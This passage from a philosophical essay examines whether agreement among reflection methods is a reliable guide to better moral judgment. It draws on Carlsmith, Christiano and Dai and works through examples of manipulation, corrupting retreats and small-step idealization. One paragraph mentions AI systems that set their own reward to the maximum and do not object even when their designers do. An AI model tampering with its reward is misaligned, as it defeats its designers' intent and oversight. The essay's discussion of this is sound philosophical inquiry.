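He therefore preferred not to fix a method in advance. He thought a person should use her best judgment at the time to decide how to reflect, and also to decide how to make that decision. If her views become less coherent along the way, she may have made a specific mistake that she can correct. If she hasn't, he saw nothing wrong with the incoherence.

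His critic answered that Yudkowsky's theory needs fixed definitions of extrapolation and coherence, because people who each chose their own method would almost certainly end up with very different values. The defender worried less about such differences than about errors. He wanted to begin with long reflection because it is one of the mildest ways to change a mind, and more drastic changes could go wrong in ways nobody yet knows how to recognize.

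The critic then asked the defender to imagine someone who thinks long reflection is dangerous for an ordinary human and that coherence has nothing to do with what is right. This person would rather theorize for a while, then start modifying himself, and finally negotiate a merger with versions of himself that had taken other paths. The critic asked whose method the defender would use to work out this person's values if he controlled the AI's design.

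The defender said he would think about it more, or try to find a reliable process for deciding, which leaves the question open. But he suggested a way to make long reflection safer. Groups of people could each work for a limited time, then pass their writings to new groups, who would filter them. If a thousand groups worked on the same problem, some might fall for an infectious idea that did nothing to solve it. We should therefore give less weight to suggestions that come up rarely and haven't survived a further check.

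This safeguard relies on agreement again, so it fails if most of the groups fall for the same idea.

### The argument step by step

We can turn the defender's remark about coherence into an argument.

1. When Ruth reflects on moral questions, she wants her mind to become more reliable, so that it gets them right more often.
2. She cannot observe how reliable it is on those questions.
3. When people reflect in familiar ways, agreement between their methods usually accompanies improvement.
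4. That link can fail when someone changes a mind in order to produce agreement.
5. So agreement is only a proxy for what Ruth wants, and she should not aim at it.

Shoppers use a tomato's colour as a proxy for ripeness, because red tomatoes are usually ripe. But growers can pick tomatoes green and redden them with ethylene gas, and these often have less taste, so colour is a less reliable guide when growers are trying to produce it.

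The critic thought the first premise needed explaining, because a rule of thumb normally approximates something we can define, and nobody had defined what it is for a mind to be right. The defender doubted that any human could. He thought a person has only her present judgment, which she knows is fallible, and she can use it to criticize any standard she writes down, including a rule of logic or a list of her own preferences. People can sensibly look for something they can't define, as they looked for ripe fruit long before chemists could explain ripeness, though they could check the fruit by tasting it.

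The argument fits moral realism best. If idealizing subjectivism is true, a conclusion that all of Ruth's idealized selves share may simply *be* the right one for her, so their agreement wouldn't be a proxy for anything. But those selves can't include everyone that a drug or a skilful speech might turn her into.

Someone might also reject the premise because they want coherence for its own sake. Carlsmith considers this in an essay on why anti-realists should bother to systematize their values. Some anti-realists appeal to a basic preference for consistency, and others to the money that inconsistent people can lose. Francene, a character in *On the limits of idealized values*, prefers a holiday in New York to one in San Francisco, San Francisco to Los Angeles, and Los Angeles to New York. If she pays $10 for each swap, three swaps return her to where she started, $30 poorer.

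Carlsmith finds both answers unsatisfying. Francene has a reason to break the circle, but she could break it in any of three places, and she can't tell from her losses which to choose. Her example also concerns internal coherence, which doesn't guarantee agreement between methods.

Premise 2 is nearly right. Ruth can observe some of what affects her reliability, such as how often she makes a logical error or believes a false statistic, but not whether she gives loyalty the right weight.

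The evidence for premise 3 is mixed. Suppose Alfred and his sister disagree about whether he should spend his savings on keeping Doggo happy, and then both learn that Doggo is a robot without consciousness. They will probably stop disagreeing, and both will have learned something important. When a factual mistake causes a disagreement, correcting the mistake often ends the disagreement. It is much less clear what happens to disagreements that remain once everyone has the facts. Freivogel's simulated people came to agree more even though they had no moral truth to find.

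A calculation shows why premise 4 matters. Suppose a hundred people reflect in familiar ways, and fifty of them improve. Forty of the fifty who improve find that their methods agree, as do ten of the fifty who don't. Someone whose methods agree then has a 40/50, or 80%, chance of having improved. Now suppose an adviser gives all hundred people a treatment that makes their methods agree and does nothing else. Everyone's methods now agree, but only fifty people have improved, so the chance is 50%, the same as if we hadn't checked for agreement. If the treatment also undoes the improvement in twenty people, the chance falls to 30%.

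### Agreement with and without improvement

In the simplest case, the same change improves a mind and brings its methods into agreement. Suppose Ruth's debate with her critics had at first ended in no, while her other two methods had given yes. The debate ended that way because the councillor cited a survey in which people who cared about everyone did less to help anyone. Ruth then discovers that the survey compared students, who cared about the whole world but had no money, with pensioners, who cared about their town and had money. She repeats the debate without the survey and reaches a yes. Her methods now agree because she has corrected a mistake, and she would have been right to correct it even if that had made them disagree.

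Every method might also lead through the same corrupting experience. Suppose the best books on giving, the most vivid films about malaria and the best critics are all at one ten-day retreat, and almost everyone who attends comes to worship its founder. Whichever method Ruth uses, she goes to the retreat and comes home believing that she should give the founder her money. She could test for this by finding books and critics elsewhere. Carlsmith imagines a version that nobody could test for. One of the ideas that a fully informed mind has to meet might take over every idealized version of him, whatever precautions they take, and still be in some sense wrong. They would then all agree. He isn't sure that idealizing subjectivists can call this a mistake, although he also finds the example slightly odd, because many of them think that a fully informed mind could value anything.

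Improvement can reduce agreement when a person learns to see differences she used to miss. For example, Ruth might realize that her original question combined several questions, and then apply all three methods to each one.

| Question | Working through cases | Learning and imagining | Arguing with critics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does distance by itself weaken a person's claim to help? | No | No | No |
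| Do shared institutions strengthen it? | No | No clear answer | Yes |
| May Ruth favour her neighbours even if they matter no more than strangers? | Yes | No | Yes |

Her methods now agree only about distance, but she understands the subject better than before. If she aimed for agreement, she would have a reason to forget the distinctions.

The defender of long reflection gave his own example of a better mind that is less coherent. A mind could change how it reasons and become much better at working out the facts it needs for its decisions, but with a tiny risk of contradicting itself. Someone who wants to make the right decisions should probably accept that change, even though a mind that cared only about avoiding contradictions would refuse it.

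People face a milder form of this choice whenever they are short of time. Giovanni's three beliefs about suits and drowning children conflict only when he holds all three, since any two are consistent. If Ruth has forty moral beliefs and wants to find every conflict of this kind, she has to check 9,880 sets of three. At a minute each, that would take about 165 hours, which she could instead use to learn about malaria.

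People can also produce agreement by discarding whatever conflicts. The most extreme way to make a person coherent would be to turn her atoms into a machine whose only goal is making paperclips. Nobody would call this an improvement, because the machine doesn't have her preferences. Gentler techniques are harder to judge, because if a person wants conflicting things, we need an account of what she prefers before we can tell whether a technique has preserved her preferences. Philosophers don't agree on one.

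Ruth could also drop whichever value causes the most conflicts, such as her concern for her neighbours, but the number of conflicts a value causes doesn't measure how much it matters to her. Carlsmith asks why consistency should be able to eliminate other values, instead of being one value among many. He suspects there is a good answer but doesn't give one in the essay.

### Telling insight from manipulation

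Ruth could apply the proxy argument only if she could tell improvement from corruption at least sometimes. Carlsmith gives two examples in which this is hard even for someone who knows exactly what will happen.

The first is a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists. Carlsmith supposes that he thinks of himself as an altruist and learns, to his dismay, that the novel would convert him too. It contains no falsehoods or errors of logic. It might be a form of brainwashing, or it might reveal a more compelling way to live. He can already predict that he would believe the second after reading it, but this doesn't tell him whether he would be right.

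The second is a machine that produces bliss. People who spend time in it come to see doing so as the highest good, because it rewards their brains so strongly. The reward is the same kind they get from travel, good food or love. It is hard to tell whether they have become addicted or have discovered how good the experience is. Galaxy Joe, with his mirrors and light, presents the same difficulty on a larger scale.

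Agreement across methods doesn't help Ruth decide whether to read the novel. Suppose reading it would make her answer no, whatever else she did. All three of her methods would then end in no if she made the novel part of each, and in yes if she left it out of each, so they would agree perfectly in either case.

To separate persuasion from manipulation, Carlsmith considers asking whether the influence would have worked with any content. If an orator could convince Ruth of anything, she has little reason to trust what he happens to convince her of. But people who love the town where they grew up would have loved a different town if they had grown up there, and few of us would call that manipulation. The test also fails to flag the novel, which converts its readers because of its content and might have no effect if that content were different.

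We usually object to the orator because his power to convince doesn't depend on whether he is right. A realist can make the same objection to moral persuasion, though she would have to know some moral truths to tell which speakers it applies to. An anti-realist can't make this objection about basic values, because she denies that there is an independent truth about them.

Another test is whether someone would keep a conviction after learning where it came from. In one of Carlsmith's examples, Betty feels passionately about a cause, but would reject those feelings if she knew they came from wanting to impress her friend Beatrice. The test works well for Betty, and Ruth could use it on the retreat, but it doesn't settle the case of the machine. Its users may know all about the reward signals and still think that bliss is the highest good, just as a father can learn how evolution produced his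 love for his daughter and love her no less.

### A mind that approves of how it was made

Carlsmith says that a mind's approval of the procedure that produced it is too easy to obtain to show that the procedure improved it. If a procedure leads Ruth to certain values, she will probably approve of the procedure because it gave her those values. Someone who brainwashed her into maximizing paperclips could also make her see the brainwashing as the moment she learned what matters.

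Such approval is weak evidence that a procedure is good. Suppose that 99% of minds produced by a good procedure approve of it, and so do 95% of minds produced by a corrupting one. If Ruth starts out thinking that a procedure is equally likely to be good or corrupting, the resulting mind's approval raises her confidence that it is good from 0.50 to only 0.51. Disapproval would lower her confidence from 0.50 to 0.17. So it makes sense for Ruth to reject procedures that the resulting minds regret, but not to treat a lack of regret as much reason to accept one.

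The defender of long reflection seems to have overlooked this. He said that a mind that kept correcting itself would end up with no past mistakes to regret, because regretting something means recognizing an error, and the mind could correct most errors. But the mind that loves paperclips has nothing to regret either. *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems* describes reflective equilibrium as a process whose test for being finished refers to the process itself, and finds the same feature in AI systems that tamper with their own reward. An AI that has set its reward to the maximum does not object to the result, even if its designers do.

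If all of Ruth's methods have ended in yes, asking each resulting version of her about the other methods adds little to their agreement. Each version will tend to approve of the other methods because they reached the answer she thinks is right, so the approval follows from the agreement.

Approval afterwards is too easy to obtain, so Ruth could instead decide whether she approves of a procedure before she uses it. Carlsmith points out that a person can turn against a method when she learns that it would take away something she cherishes. Requiring approval beforehand would protect Ruth from the retreat, but it can be too strict. It might also have kept her from her first method, because she began by thinking that distance matters and could have rejected any procedure that would change her mind.

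### Incoherence as a warning

Defenders of coherence can reply that we have nothing else to judge by. To doubt the novel, Ruth has to compare its message with something else she believes, and she can't examine her values without relying on some of them. In 2011, physicists measured neutrinos that seemed to travel faster than light. Most of their colleagues doubted the measurement because it conflicted with relativity, and the cause turned out to be faulty equipment.

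The reply is right that we can't do without coherence. But the physicists responded to the conflict by looking for a mistake, not by ignoring the measurement, and they found a badly connected cable. Likewise, if one of Ruth's methods gives yes and another no, she should look for a false statistic, a misleading example or a muddled question. If she finds one, she should correct it and accept whatever answer follows. Otherwise, she can leave the conflict unresolved, because it may reflect a real difficulty in the question.

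This doesn't bring a moral judgment into the search itself, but Ruth may need to make one when the search is over. She can't learn from a cable whether she has given too much weight to loyalty. She also can't use incoherence to detect an influence that affects all her beliefs, including the ones she would use to examine it, so the reply doesn't help with the idea that takes over every version of Carlsmith.

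It also wouldn't persuade the person in the critic's example, who thinks coherence has nothing to do with what is right. He need not be irrational, because he could accept that contradictory claims can't all be true and still deny that claims on which many methods agree are more likely to be true than others.

### Small steps

The AI researcher Paul Christiano suggests a middle way between approval beforehand and approval afterwards. He agrees that "good" can't be defined as what an idealized self would judge good, but he thinks such judgments are a useful guide for people too busy dealing with catastrophe or conflict to work out what is good directly. To avoid accepting a procedure just because it approves of itself, he would take small steps and have each stage approve the next before it happens.

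Suppose Ruth is cold, tired and worried about her rent. She can easily agree that she would be a better judge after a night's sleep. Once rested, she might decide to take a month off, and during that month she might invite some experts to stay. At each stage she hands the hard questions to someone much like herself who is slightly better placed to answer them. She never has to trust galaxy Joe, and she would have to approve the retreat while she could still see what was wrong with it.

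A long series of small steps can still lead Ruth to views she would have rejected at the start. If each step reduces the weight she gives her neighbours by 1%, she may hardly notice any of them, but after 69 steps the weight has halved (0.99⁶⁹ ≈ 0.5). This change may be corruption or learning. A child who studies mathematics one lesson at a time also ends up believing things that would have seemed absurd to her at the beginning. But the child can check each lesson against a proof, whereas Ruth can check each step only by using judgment that the earlier steps have already changed.

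Christiano expects the simple version of the proposal to lose most of its value after a few steps have dealt with the most urgent and obvious problems. People would then face hard questions about which kinds of idealization are best, and finally about values themselves. He also thinks that even the easy steps involve value judgments. A person has conflicting desires, and different ways of idealizing her may balance them differently, much as the first reforms in a group can change who holds power. For example, if Ruth sleeps before she decides, the anger she felt while watching the news has less influence on her decision, though that anger may have been a proper response to what she saw.

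So small steps also bring in moral judgments, but they divide those judgments into pieces that a person can examine one at a time. This advantage over a single leap is greatest at the beginning, when Ruth can still recognize a bad step by her current standards.

### Improving how people judge

The philosophers G. Owen Schaefer and Julian Savulescu recommend improving how people reach moral judgments instead of giving them particular conclusions. The things they would improve include logical competence, conceptual understanding, knowledge of facts, openness, empathy and freedom from bias. Ruth could test herself for each of these without asking whether her methods agree, but she would also need moral judgments to use them.

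| Capacity | What Ruth could test | Where she needs a moral judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Logical competence | Whether she notices that three of her beliefs conflict | Which belief to give up |
| Conceptual understanding | Whether she can explain how mattering equally differs from having an equal claim to her help | Which differences are morally important |
| Knowledge of facts | How much she knows about malaria and bed nets | Which facts are relevant |
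| Openness | Whether she can state an opponent's argument fairly | How seriously to take the view that people must sometimes kill at random |
| Empathy | Whether she can tell what other people feel | Whose feelings to attend to, and how much they should count |
| Freedom from bias | Whether the order of the cases changes her answer | Whether special concern for her neighbours is itself a bias |

The objection is weakest against logical competence. Three beliefs that contradict each other can't all be true, whatever the moral truth is, and someone who notices this knows more than someone who doesn't. But logic doesn't determine which of his three beliefs Giovanni should give up. It would also help Bill work out what follows from his view about killing at random, but it wouldn't give him a better view to start from.

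Empathy does more to change people's conclusions, but whether it improves their judgment is also more of a moral question. If Ruth learned to feel the distress of anyone she could picture, she might understand the people in the malaria ward better but also neglect a larger number of people she couldn't picture. Whether her judgment had improved would depend partly on how much those other people count, which is close to the question she wanted to answer.

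Bias raises a similar problem. Most people would agree that the order of two cases shouldn't affect a verdict, and Ruth can treat an order effect as a defect without knowing which verdict is right. But Carlsmith asks what a bias in someone's values could be if there is no independent truth about values for it to lead her away from. An anti-realist could reply that a bias is an influence the person would reject if she knew about it. That definition fits Betty and her friend Beatrice, but it depends on the person's own attitudes.

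These tests can still help Ruth interpret agreement. Suppose her methods begin to agree after the retreat, but she can no longer state the theorist's argument in a way he would accept and has forgotten the strongest evidence against the founder. She has good reason to distrust that agreement, because she has become worse at several things that make people reliable. She has more reason to welcome agreement if it emerges while she is getting better at those things.

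However, the tests would probably fail in the case of the novel, because an egoist can be logical, well informed, open to argument and good at reading other people's feelings. If Ruth thinks that caring about others is part of good moral judgment, she can add it to her list, but then she has decided against the novel before reading it.

Dai thinks we still don't know how to reflect on values in the right way. In his view, finding a solution seems to require a breakthrough in *metaphilosophy*, the study of what philosophy is and how to do it. The solution would also have to be so convincing that everyone ended up agreeing with it. He adds that moral views are in large part a competition for status, and that people rarely discuss this because admitting it would lower their own status. If so, Ruth and her critics may all be influenced by how generous they sound, and none of them is likely to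 mention it. Dai is right to ask that the solution be correct as well as convincing, since everyone would also agree with an idea that took over their minds, whether or not it was correct.
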